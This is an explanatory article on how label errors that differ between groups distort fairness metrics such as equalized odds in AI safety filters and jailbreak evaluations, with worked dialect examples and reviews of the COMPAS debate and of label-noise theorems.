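# Safety evaluations scored against flawed or biased labels

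## Labels, error rates and parity in safety testing

Companies that run chatbots and online platforms rely on automated safety systems, such as filters that block harmful messages, training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, and defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a chatbot to comply with such requests). To learn how well one of these systems works, testers run it on a set of examples and compare its decisions with labels, which record whether each example was judged harmful. Human raters supply many of the labels and other AI models supply the rest. Both make mistakes, and they may make more on some dialects, groups of people or tested models than on others.

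Suppose a company tests a message filter on 1,000 messages in each of two dialects, A and B. Paid raters have labeled every message harmful or harmless. Measured against their labels, the filter misses 20% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones in each dialect. But the raters all grew up speaking dialect A, and they mistook 100 harmless messages in dialect B, mostly jokes and rough greetings, for threats. What do the equal error rates show about how the filter treats speakers of dialect B? Should the company have delayed the test until it had better labels?

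A message's *true status* is whether it really is harmful under a stated criterion. Testers can seldom observe this directly, so they rely on a *label*. A *label error* is a mismatch between the label and the true status, and it is *group-dependent* if it is more common for one group of items than for another, as it is here. The filter's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags as harmful. Its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag, and its *true positive rate* is the share that it does flag. A dialect's *base rate* is the share of its messages that are truly harmful. *Error rate parity*, also known as equalized odds, means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each equal across groups. Each error rate has an *observed* version, which testers compute against the labels, and a *true* version, which they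 would get against the true status.

| Messages | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, not flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A, by label (all labels correct) | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 20% | 10% |
| Dialect B, by label | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 20% | 10% |
| Dialect B, by true status | 80 | 20 | 160 | 740 | 20% | 17.8% |

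The company sees only the first two rows, which are identical. In the third row, the 100 misread messages are correctly counted as harmless. The base rate for dialect B is then 10%, half the rate calculated from the labels, and the filter is nearly twice as likely to flag a harmless message in dialect B as one in dialect A.

The third row depends on the assumption that the filter flags 80 of the 100 misread messages, the same proportion as for everything else the raters marked harmful. A filter trained on labels from the same raters could easily behave this way, since it would have learned to read the dialect as they do. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), observed that test labels are often biased in the same way as the classifier trained on such labels, and that very few papers on the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy mention this. If the filter's mistakes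 overlapped differently with the raters' mistakes, the third row could change while the first two stayed the same.

### How parity became a test of fairness

Error rate parity owes much of its prominence to an argument about criminal courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

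Northpointe replied with a different test, predictive parity, which requires that people with high scores reoffend at the same rate in each group. The tool looked fine by that measure, even in ProPublica's own counts, where 63% of high-scoring black defendants and 59% of high-scoring white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that the score might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

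Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two tests could not both come out equal in this population. If *p* is a group's base rate and PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the Broward data *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Hold PPV equal across the groups while *p* differs, and the two error rates cannot both be equal as well, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. So choosing a fairness test means choosing which inequality to put up with.

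The general definition had come a few months after ProPublica's article, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They write *Y* for the outcome, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *A* for the group, and say that a predictor satisfies equalized odds if *Ŷ* is independent of *A* once *Y* is known. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups this comes to

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

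The test requires groups to have equal false positive rates (*y* = 0) and equal true positive rates (*y* = 1). It needs only the prediction, group and outcome for each case, so an outsider can apply it to a system whose workings are secret. A perfect predictor always passes this test, but it fails the older standard of demographic parity whenever base rates differ, because that standard requires the system to flag the same share of every group.

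All of this assumes that *Y* is what the paper calls the "true outcome". That assumption is fairly safe in its worked example on credit scores, where *Y* records whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within the next 18 to 24 months. But Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of the outcome "might in itself be unreliable or biased", and they say that passing the test does not conclusively prove fairness, nor does failing it prove unfairness. The warning applies even to the case that made parity famous, in which ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. Chouldechova pointed out that, according to FBI statistics, police in 2015 had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, comparing error rates may mislead. Researchers can investigate this possibility by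 testing scores against a different outcome.

The problem is worse for a message filter than for a lender, because no later event like a missed payment shows whether a message was harmful. Testers therefore use the raters' label as *Y*. Equalized odds was attractive because a perfect predictor satisfies it, but this becomes awkward when *Y* is a label. A filter that reproduces the raters' verdicts exactly, including their misreadings, has *Ŷ* = *Y* in every case and so satisfies equalized odds.

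### Where safety labels come from

Choosing who does the labelling involves a trade-off between expertise and cost. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Position*, using the example of finding text in a chatbot's output that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the relevant patterns of language, and members of the groups concerned know from experience how such text affects them. Crowdworkers, people whom a company hires online for small tasks, are probably the cheapest option but may need more training. All labellers need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the testers need pilot rounds to find ambiguities in them.

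In jailbreak tests, the labels often come from an automated judge, a classifier or language model that decides whether an output is harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "judge" more broadly for anything that returns a yes or a no, whether that is one or more people, a function that searches the reply for a fixed string, or a large language model instructed to grade. Some teams train their own judge, as Huang and colleagues did by fine-tuning a small language model called BERT in one of the jailbreak studies that the paper re-examines. A judge trained on earlier human ratings needs particular care because it can repeat the raters' misreadings in tests they never saw, possibly without anyone realizing that the results still depend on human opinion.

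*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for language models as judges: scoring a system's performance, giving feedback while developers train it, and labelling or generating data. If one model did all three for one filter, a mistake it made about dialect B would affect the filter, the labels used to test it and its score.

The groups in a parity test can be dialects, languages or the tested models themselves, as well as groups of people. When one judge grades the replies of five chatbots, each chatbot's replies form a group. If the judge errs more often on one chatbot's replies than on another's, two equally safe models can appear to differ in attack success rate. This rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge marks the tested model as having complied. Using the same procedure for every group does not prevent this problem. Chouldechova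 and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in a system deployed in Canada, where English and French need a common definition of toxic speech but different procedures for detecting it.

### Wrong labels and unsettled criteria

The word "harmful" often lacks the definite meaning assumed so far, and this changes what it means for a label to be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the problem using a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who divided measurement into four levels. The first is a loose concept, such as harm or safety, with all the conflicting things that people mean by it. The second narrows the concept to a precise criterion that states what counts. The third is an instrument for applying the criterion, consisting of either raters with their guidelines or a judge, together with a rule for combining verdicts. The fourth is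 the number produced by running the instrument on a set of examples, such as an error rate or an attack success rate.

For jailbreak tests, they give the middle levels a notation. The criterion is a function *s* that takes a request and the model's reply and returns 1 if the reply is undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. They call *s* an oracle because testers generally cannot consult it. Testers want to draw conclusions about *s* but have only the judge *J*, which takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. In the dialect example's terms, the value of *s* is the true status, the value of *J* is the label, and a label error occurs when the two differ.

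The paper calls a mismatch between *s* and *J* measurement error, and a mismatch between the loose concept and *s* a conceptual gap. A criterion can be clear and still useless. In the paper's example, undesirable behaviour is defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without a mistake, and the resulting number would give no information about safety.

More often, nobody has fixed *s* at all. One benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, by Chu and colleagues, has 160 requests that are supposed to break AI providers' usage policies. Ten concern political activities, and Chu and colleagues reported that the best jailbreak in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten requests with the wording of OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly break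 the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. One of the seven asks for help in creating a chatbot for political advocacy on social media. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, replied with general instructions that would be of little use to a person without technical skills. The policy forbids the model to "perform or facilitate" campaigning. It seems fair to say that a judge could decide either way on whether such weak instructions "facilitate" campaigning without making an error, because there is no right answer until somebody decides what the word covers.

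Suppose a message in dialect B contains a friendly idiom that sounds like a threat to outsiders, and raters must judge whether the writer threatens violence. A rater who marks it harmful has misapplied a clear criterion, and a speaker of the dialect can correct the label. Another message in the dialect contains a slur that members of a group use affectionately among themselves, and the instructions ask only whether the message is "offensive". Raters will disagree about it. Hiring better raters may change how many choose each label, but there is no correct label until the instructions define "offensive". Wallach and colleagues describe the same problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both start from high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to use their own, which may contradict each other about whether, for example, a true generalization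 about a group counts.

Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about the criterion from arguments about the instrument, partly because different people are equipped to take part in each. Users, policymakers and members of a marginalized community can all say what they consider demeaning text. Someone with a disability might object, for instance, that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Few of them could find a bug that drops one pattern from the total score. Without a written criterion, these choices are still made, but in rating guidelines and code that outsiders will have trouble getting at.

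A false positive rate has a true value only relative to a settled criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues say that without one it is not meaningful to talk about a judge's accuracy, and they urge caution about the published accuracy figures they cite, since jailbreak studies seldom state what counts as success. Real cases often involve both mislabeling and an unsettled criterion, because most written criteria settle most messages but leave some undecided. A disputed label may therefore be a mistake, or the criterion may not settle that message, and it can take some work to tell which.

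### Reliability and validity

Agreement among raters measures the reliability of labels, which is whether repeating the measurement gives the same answer. It doesn't establish their validity, which is whether they measure what they are claimed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote a short version of the distinction, with "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Their example of poor reliability is a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that scored Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity is harder to check, and they regard it as a matter of degree.

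Averaging reduces random error but does not remove systematic error, as measurements of height show. Each measurement is a person's true height plus an error. If the errors are as likely to be high as low, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study which found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of these profiles would therefore produce a very stable but wrong estimate of the height gap between men and women.

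Dialect B has the same problem. If one rater marks a harmless message harmful through inattention, a majority vote with a few more raters will probably correct it. If all the raters share the misreading, adding more makes the label more stable but still false. More generally, Chehbouni and colleagues describe random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Confidence intervals don't help either, because they describe how much a result would vary from sample to sample, and every sample would contain the same misreading.

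Researchers have mostly defended automated judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings themselves may not be valid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that researchers gave raters vague instructions and defined rating criteria inconsistently or not at all. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach argue that COMPAS risk scores would probably correlate well with other scores that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security. A judge that agreed with the company's raters on every message in dialect B would score 100% on agreement but mark the same 100 harmless messages as harmful.

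## What equal error rates against a biased label imply mathematically

An observed error rate depends both on how a filter behaves and on how often the labels are wrong. If we know how the filter's mistakes overlap with the raters' mistakes, we can calculate the observed rates from the true ones. A few small examples show that when one set of rates is equal across groups, the other often cannot be.

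### The link between observed and true rates

Consider the messages in one dialect that raters labelled harmful. Some of them really are harmful and the rest are label errors. Let *P* be the share that really are. Suppose also that the filter treats a misread harmless message just as it treats any other harmless message. It will then flag the harmful part of this pile at its true positive rate (TPR) and the misread part at its false positive rate (FPR), so

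observed TPR = TPR × *P* + FPR × (1 − *P*).

The messages labelled harmless work the same way. If *Q* is the share of them that are really harmful, then

observed FPR = TPR × *Q* + FPR × (1 − *Q*).

To see where the assumption comes in, write *L* for the label, *Y* for the true status, *Ŷ* for the filter's decision and *A* for the group. The following split is always valid:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *L* = 1, *A* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *L* = 1, *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) × *P* + Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *L* = 1, *Y* = 0, *A* = *a*) × (1 − *P*).

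If *Ŷ* is independent of *L* given *Y* and *A*, *L* drops out of the two probabilities on the right, leaving the true positive rate and the false positive rate. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves this formula for several models of label error.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades, because they usually have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reviews this work and calls the observed rates "apparent" and their difference from the true rates "gold standard bias."

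Under the independence assumption, each observed rate is an average of the two true rates. A filter that does better than chance can therefore never look better than it is, and it usually looks worse, by an amount that depends on *P* and *Q*. If *P* and *Q* are the same in every group, the distortion is the same too, and equal observed rates mean equal true rates (unless *P* equals *Q*, in which case the labels carry no information). If *P* and *Q* differ between groups, a filter with equal true rates will usually have unequal observed rates.

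### A filter that copies its labels

In another version of the two-dialect company example, both dialects contain the same amount of real harm. Each has 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. The raters label dialect A perfectly. In dialect B they recognise all 200 harmful messages but also mark 200 of the 800 harmless ones as harmful. Dialect B then has 400 messages labelled harmful, so *P* is 50%. *Q* is zero because the raters missed no harm.

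The table compares three filters that the company might test on these messages. One has learned to reproduce the labels exactly, one never makes a mistake, and one catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both dialects.

| Filter | Observed TPR (A / B) | Observed FPR (A / B) | True TPR (A / B) | True FPR (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 25% |
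| Makes no mistakes | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 90% / 50% | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% |

Measured against the biased labels, the copying filter makes no errors and so has equal error rates across dialects, but it wrongly flags a quarter of the harmless messages in dialect B. The flawless filter appears to miss half the harm in that dialect. A company that relied on these measured rates would choose the copying filter.

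The formula gives the third filter's 50% as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5. The filter flags 180 of the 200 harmful messages and 20 of the 200 misread ones, or 200 out of 400. Its observed false positive rate is correct in both dialects because every message the raters labelled harmless is harmless.

A tester who saw 90% in dialect A and 50% in dialect B would probably conclude that the filter was missing harm in dialect B, and might ask for a stricter setting there. Suppose the company requires the filter to flag 90% of messages marked harmful and 10% of those marked harmless in dialect B, as it does in dialect A. The filter must then flag 360 of the 400 messages marked harmful. Only 200 of those 400 are harmful, so at least 160 of the flags fall on misread messages. The filter must also flag 60 of the 600 messages marked harmless, all of which are harmless. That makes at least 220 wrong flags among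 800 harmless messages, or 27.5%, compared with 10% in dialect A.

This last calculation holds however the filter's mistakes overlap with the raters'. With labels as skewed as these, any filter that shows parity at 90% and 10% must treat the two dialects unequally. The company could discover this only if it knew how many labels were wrong. It could estimate that number from a small set of carefully labelled messages (a trusted sample), or test how its conclusions change under different assumed amounts of label error, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) do in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

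### Equally accurate raters are not enough

Hiring raters who are equally accurate in every dialect may not be enough. Suppose the new raters mislabel 10% of harmless messages in both dialects and never miss a harmful one, but this time 20% of the messages in dialect A and 50% of those in dialect B are harmful.

In dialect A the raters mark 280 messages as harmful, 200 correctly and 80 wrongly, so *P* is about 71%. In dialect B they mark 550, 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, so *P* is about 91%. The filter catches 90% of truly harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both dialects, but its observed true positive rate is about 67% in dialect A and 83% in dialect B. The gap appears because dialect A has more harmless messages for raters to mislabel and fewer harmful ones, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the messages marked harmful.

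If the false positive rate stays at 10%, even a filter that caught every harmful message in dialect A would score only 74% there, so the company could close the gap only by making the filter worse in dialect B. To match the 67%, the filter would have to miss 27% of harmful messages in dialect B instead of 10%.

This is Chouldechova's formula again, with raters in place of the COMPAS score and *P* as the predictive value of their labels. So even if the raters satisfy equalized odds, a fair filter can fail equalized odds when it is scored against their labels.

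Testers often favour true and false positive rates because these do not depend on how common the harm is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) showed with simulated data that both rates do vary with how common the harm is once the reference labels contain errors.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study equal calibration, Northpointe's kind of test, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of harm in every group. Under the same independence assumption, they prove that equal calibration against the labels carries over to the truth if label error rates are the same across groups, even if base rates differ.

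If label error rates differ between groups, however, equal calibration on the labels generally means unequal true calibration. The original raters mislabelled a quarter of harmless messages in dialect B. At a score where they marked 40% of messages harmful in both dialects, 40% really are harmful in dialect A, but only 20% are in dialect B. The other 20% in dialect B are harmless messages marked harmful, which is a quarter of the 80% that are harmless.

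### When the filter knows only its labels

The formula does not hold for the copying filter because the filter's mistakes are not independent of the raters'. It flags every harmless message the raters misread and no other harmless message. With a true TPR of 100%, a true FPR of 25% and a *P* of 50%, the formula gives an observed TPR of 62.5% in dialect B, but the actual figure is 100%.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, offer a result that does fit this filter. Let *e*₁ be the share of harmful messages that raters label harmless, and *e*₀ the share of harmless messages that they label harmful. The paper's Lemma 1 calculates the true rates in each group from the observed ones:

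TPR = (1 − *e*₁) × observed TPR + *e*₁ × observed FPR,

FPR = *e*₀ × observed TPR + (1 − *e*₀) × observed FPR.

The lemma assumes that the filter's decisions carry no information about the truth beyond what the label records. Among messages labelled harmful, the filter must therefore flag the truly harmful ones and those labelled harmful by mistake at the same rate. The earlier assumption was nearly the opposite, that the filter responds to a message's true status regardless of its label.

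Two theorems follow. By Theorem 2, if *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the same in every group, a filter that satisfies equalized odds on the labels also has equal true positive rates, and the lemma gives equal false positive rates by the same step. Theorem 3 covers label error that differs between groups. For a filter with equalized odds on the labels,

true TPR gap = |observed TPR − observed FPR| × |difference in *e*₁|,

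true FPR gap = |observed TPR − observed FPR| × |difference in *e*₀|.

The copying filter is an easy check of the theorem. Its observed rates are 100% and 0% in both dialects, *e*₁ is zero in both, and *e*₀ is zero in dialect A and 25% in dialect B. The theorem gives no gap in true positive rates and a gap of 25 points in false positive rates, which matches the table. The theorem also holds for the company's first test, in which the raters misread 100 of 900 harmless messages and the filter showed 80% and 10% in both dialects. The gap in false positive rates should be 70% of 11.1%, or 7.8 points, and the actual rates were 17.8% and 10%.

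Wang and colleagues point out that as such a filter does better against the labels, the first factor grows, which increases the true disparity. More training on the same labels, or a more capable model, would widen the gap while improving the score.

Theorem 2 is compatible with the example of the equally accurate raters, where base rates made a fair filter look unfair, because the two results concern different filters. For the filter in that example, which truly catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%, Lemma 1 would convert the observed rates of 50% and 10% in dialect B into true rates of 50% and 20%, both wrong. An auditor has to know which assumption about the filter is closer to the truth before converting observed rates into true ones.

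The paper justifies its assumption by noting that the classifier learned only from the labels. That is not quite enough, because if raters mislabel each message independently and with the same probability, a filter trained on many of their labels can still learn the underlying pattern. Its decision on a new message may then be better evidence of the truth than that message's label is.

One of the paper's examples works this way. Raters mislabel a quarter of group B's items at random, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups when scored against their labels. Its actual rates are 50% in group A and 67% in group B. The first formula reproduces these figures, while Lemma 1 would put group B at 42%, below group A instead of above it. Theorem 3 is therefore best read as a result about filters that have learned their raters' misreadings, not about every filter trained on flawed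 labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when developers enforce parity during training. They used the Adult dataset, which contains census records, to train classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they randomly flipped 30% of the labels for women. Requiring equal true positive rates brought the rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other. But the false positive rate for men, whose labels the researchers had not changed, rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%.

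### When filter and labels share some mistakes

Most real filters probably fall between these two extremes, repeating some of their raters' misreadings but not all. How many they repeat can change the observed rates considerably.

In dialect B, the filter with an actual true positive rate of 90% and an actual false positive rate of 10% wrongly flags 80 harmless messages. If none of the 80 is among the 200 that the raters misread, the observed true positive rate is 45%. If all of them are, it is 65%. If the filter's errors on harmless messages are independent of the raters' errors, it is 50%. The filter's true performance is the same in all three cases.

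Shared mistakes can also make a system look better than it is, which independent mistakes cannot do. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test truly detects 80% of cases. The reference test misses half of all cases but never gives a false alarm. If the two tests err independently, the new one appears to detect 80%, which is correct. If their results instead have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, it appears to detect 96%. A filter's measured detection rate could be inflated in the same way if the filter and the raters missed the same coded threats.

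Obradović analyzed data from a study in which participants took both a rapid COVID-19 test and a laboratory test. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that the laboratory test found. If the laboratory test itself missed 10% of infections and gave no false alarms, the rapid test's true miss rate in the same data was between 20% and 23.9%. The rate was 23.9% if the rapid test missed every infection that the laboratory test missed (10% plus 15.4% of the other 90%).

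Biased labels can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. *False Confidence* (2026), a study of software that outlines the neck bones in medical images, scored the same 76 outlines against experts' labels and against another model's predictions. The average score was about 0.89 against the experts' labels and 0.97 against the model's. With the model's labels, the ratio between the groups' scores was exactly 1, or parity. In an earlier study that the paper discusses, the labels' bias was independent of the system's, and the ratio moved from its true value of 0.871 to 0.815, further from parity.

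Independent errors tend to exaggerate a disadvantage for the mislabelled group, while shared errors tend to hide one. Testers cannot tell from the observed rates alone whether errors are independent or shared, because measuring the overlap requires knowing the true status of each message. Standard corrections for label error do not solve this problem. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors.

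There are sometimes clues that a system shares the errors in its labels. *False Confidence* recommends suspicion when a system scores much higher, and much more consistently, against automated labels than against experts. Shared errors are also to be expected when the same raters labelled the training and test data.

### When parity on biased labels helps

Requiring equal error rates on biased labels can sometimes correct for the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider a lender or employer whose records wrongly mark some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They require the classifier to accept people recorded as qualified at the same rate in both groups. They prove that, under certain conditions, the classifier that meets this requirement and is most accurate on the biased records is also the most accurate on the true data.

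If enough labels are wrong, rejecting everyone in the disadvantaged group can look like the most accurate policy. Requiring equal acceptance rates prevents this, because the classifier would then also have to reject everyone in the other group, where the labels are right, and would lose too much accuracy.

The favourable label is "qualified" in lending and "harmless" for a message filter, so the matching requirement for the filter is an equal false positive rate. This fits the worked example, where the messages labelled harmless in dialect B really were harmless, so the flawless filter's observed false positive rates were correct. Blum and Stangl also show that full equalized odds does not work under this kind of labelling bias, because it rules out the best classifier. The flawless filter would fail it because its observed true positive rates are 100% and 50%.

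The theorem depends on several assumptions, and they suit harm labels to different degrees:

- The two groups have the same base rate, and the best possible classifier makes mistakes equally often in each. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings. Two dialects in a moderation dataset could easily differ, especially if the company collected the messages through user complaints.
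- Labels are correct for one group and wrong in only one direction for the other. Raters who do not know a dialect may miss its threats as well as misread its jokes.
- The disadvantaged group is not too large and the true status is not too hard to predict. This is the easiest condition to meet. If the group makes up a third of the data, it is enough that the best classifier errs on fewer than a quarter of items.
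- There is unlimited training data, and the filter can treat the groups differently or infer which group a message comes from.
- Label errors fall at random on the group's harmless messages, whatever those messages contain.

The third condition has an exact form. Let *r* be the disadvantaged group's share of the data, *η* the best classifier's error rate and *ν* the chance that a favourable label gets flipped. If no examples are missing from the data, the binding condition is

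(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0.

If two dialects are of equal size, a quarter of the harmless messages in one are mislabelled, and the best filter errs on 10% of messages, the left side is 0.575, well above zero. If it were negative, the training would produce a filter that flags everything.

The assumption that errors are random is the most likely to fail. Suppose the raters misread 200 messages in dialect B because the messages all contain the same rough greeting. A filter can learn to recognise that greeting, so the copying filter would make no mistakes by the labels, and its observed false positive rate would be zero in both dialects. It would meet the requirement and have the highest measured accuracy, so training would select it. Blum and Stangl's result protects dialect B only if the filter cannot predict which messages the raters are likely to misread, but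 raters who misunderstand a dialect seem likely to misunderstand the same expressions repeatedly.

Sharma and Deshpande also show that the theorem's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the theorem still holds when the best classifier's errors are more common on some items than on others, provided the error rate stays below one half. They extend recovery to any data distribution if the best classifier is already fair and is robust in a sense they define. These extensions loosen the link between an item's features and its true status. But the label flips in their main results are still random within the affected group, so the problem of the greeting remains.

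In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) asked more broadly which fairness criteria still hold under which data errors. They modelled a firm that chooses its decision thresholds to satisfy a criterion on biased data, then checked whether the criterion also held on the true data. The results below are restated for a message filter, with "harmless" again as the favourable label.

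| Label error | Still holds on the true data | Generally fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages from the disadvantaged group labelled harmful | Equal false positive rates; equal share flagged | Equal true positive rates |
| Harmful messages from the advantaged group labelled harmless | Equal true positive rates; equal share flagged | Equal false positive rates |

The formula for observed rates explains the pattern. A mislabelled message contaminates the set it is wrongly placed in and leaves the other set smaller but correctly labelled, so rates calculated on that other set remain correct. Equalized odds uses both sets and can fail in either case. Demographic parity, which requires an equal share flagged, is unaffected in both cases because it doesn't use the labels, but for the same reason it doesn't measure mistakes.

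A criterion can hold despite biased labels and still cause harm. When qualified members of the disadvantaged group were marked unqualified, the firm's thresholds rose for both groups, even under criteria that continued to hold. The equivalent filter would flag more harmless messages, equally in both dialects. Criteria are harder to maintain when the errors are in the features rather than the labels, such as when a transcription system garbles one dialect before the filter reads it. Liao and Naghizadeh found that in general none of the criteria holds under such errors, unless the errors affect only harmful or only harmless items.

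Experiments on three datasets mostly agreed with the theory. In credit score data, the researchers treated the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowered those for black borrowers to imitate biased labels. The fairness criteria predicted to withstand this bias did, and the violation of the one predicted to fail rose from under 0.01 to 0.04. Without any fairness requirement, even fairly mild bias would have led the lender to reject all black applicants. On a German credit dataset, one criterion that was predicted to fail held up, apparently because few people were in the category whose labels the researchers had flipped.

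### Accuracy against the wrong labels

These results also undermine the common practice of choosing between fairness methods by how much each one reduces accuracy. If testers measure accuracy on biased labels, they penalize a method that corrects the bias each time its prediction is right and the label is wrong.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, tested this by training models on the biased labels of a school performance dataset that also has unbiased ones. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on biased test labels, which is the usual trade-off. On the unbiased labels, fairer models were also more accurate, and the methods that had shown a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse. This is only one dataset, but few others have both sets of labels needed for the comparison.

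Liou (2026) presented a general version of this argument in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, at a symposium held with the machine learning conference ICML. Liou argues that the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy comes partly from confusing what researchers observe with what they want to measure. Liou assumes that group-dependent errors have corrupted a set of ideal labels, and trains the model to do well on the ideal data without knowing exactly what those errors were. Training minimises the observed error minus a correction that has an explicit formula, so developers can calculate this quantity from biased data alone. On partly artificial datasets, the method improved both accuracy and fairness over unconstrained training, as measured on the unbiased distribution. Its usefulness for harm labels would depend on whether real raters' mistakes resemble the errors Liou assumes.

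## Criminal justice and health data tested against a different outcome

The examples so far relied on assumptions about how many labels were wrong. Researchers in criminal justice and health care have re-evaluated real scoring systems against outcomes closer to what people care about, such as crimes instead of arrests and illness instead of medical bills. Neither field labels messages for harm, but these are the best documented cases of checking an earlier fairness finding against a second outcome.

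### Reoffenders the police never caught

ProPublica's label for reoffending, a new arrest within two years, misses anyone who committed a crime but was not arrested for it. The law paper *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) still raises this objection, arguing that by predicting rearrest, COMPAS takes in social biases that distort the link between offending and arrest.

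In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova ask how many of these "hidden recidivists" it would take to change the conclusion about COMPAS. Nobody can count them, so the researchers use sensitivity analysis. They assume a certain amount of label error, calculate the range of true error rates compatible with that amount and the data, and repeat this for other amounts. They also find the smallest amount of label error that could overturn a finding, so readers can judge whether that much error is plausible.

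The supposed amount is a parameter, α, the share of all defendants in a group who are hidden reoffenders. Two assumptions simplify the algebra. The first is that everyone whom police arrested again had committed a new crime, so the labels err only by missing reoffenders. The second is that the records of black defendants are correct, so all the hidden reoffenders are white. The researchers call both assumptions implausible and show in a supplement how to drop the second, which can also be read more loosely, with α as the extra hidden offending among white defendants. They had some reason to suppose that white defendants had more hidden offending, because surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

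Let *p*₀₀ be the share of a group with a low score and no new arrest, *p*₀₁ the share with a high score and no new arrest, *p*₁₀ the share with a low score and a new arrest, and *p*₁₁ the share with a high score and a new arrest. Theorem 3.2 then gives

(*p*₀₁ − α) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ *p*₀₁ / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − α),

*p*₁₀ / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (*p*₁₀ + α) / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + α).

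Both lower limits apply if every hidden reoffender had a high score, so that COMPAS was right to flag them, and both upper limits apply if they all had low scores.

In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39.4%) and 51.4% of black defendants. Setting α at 0.12 makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. This means that about 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest reoffended without being arrested again, and the other 1,194 did not reoffend.

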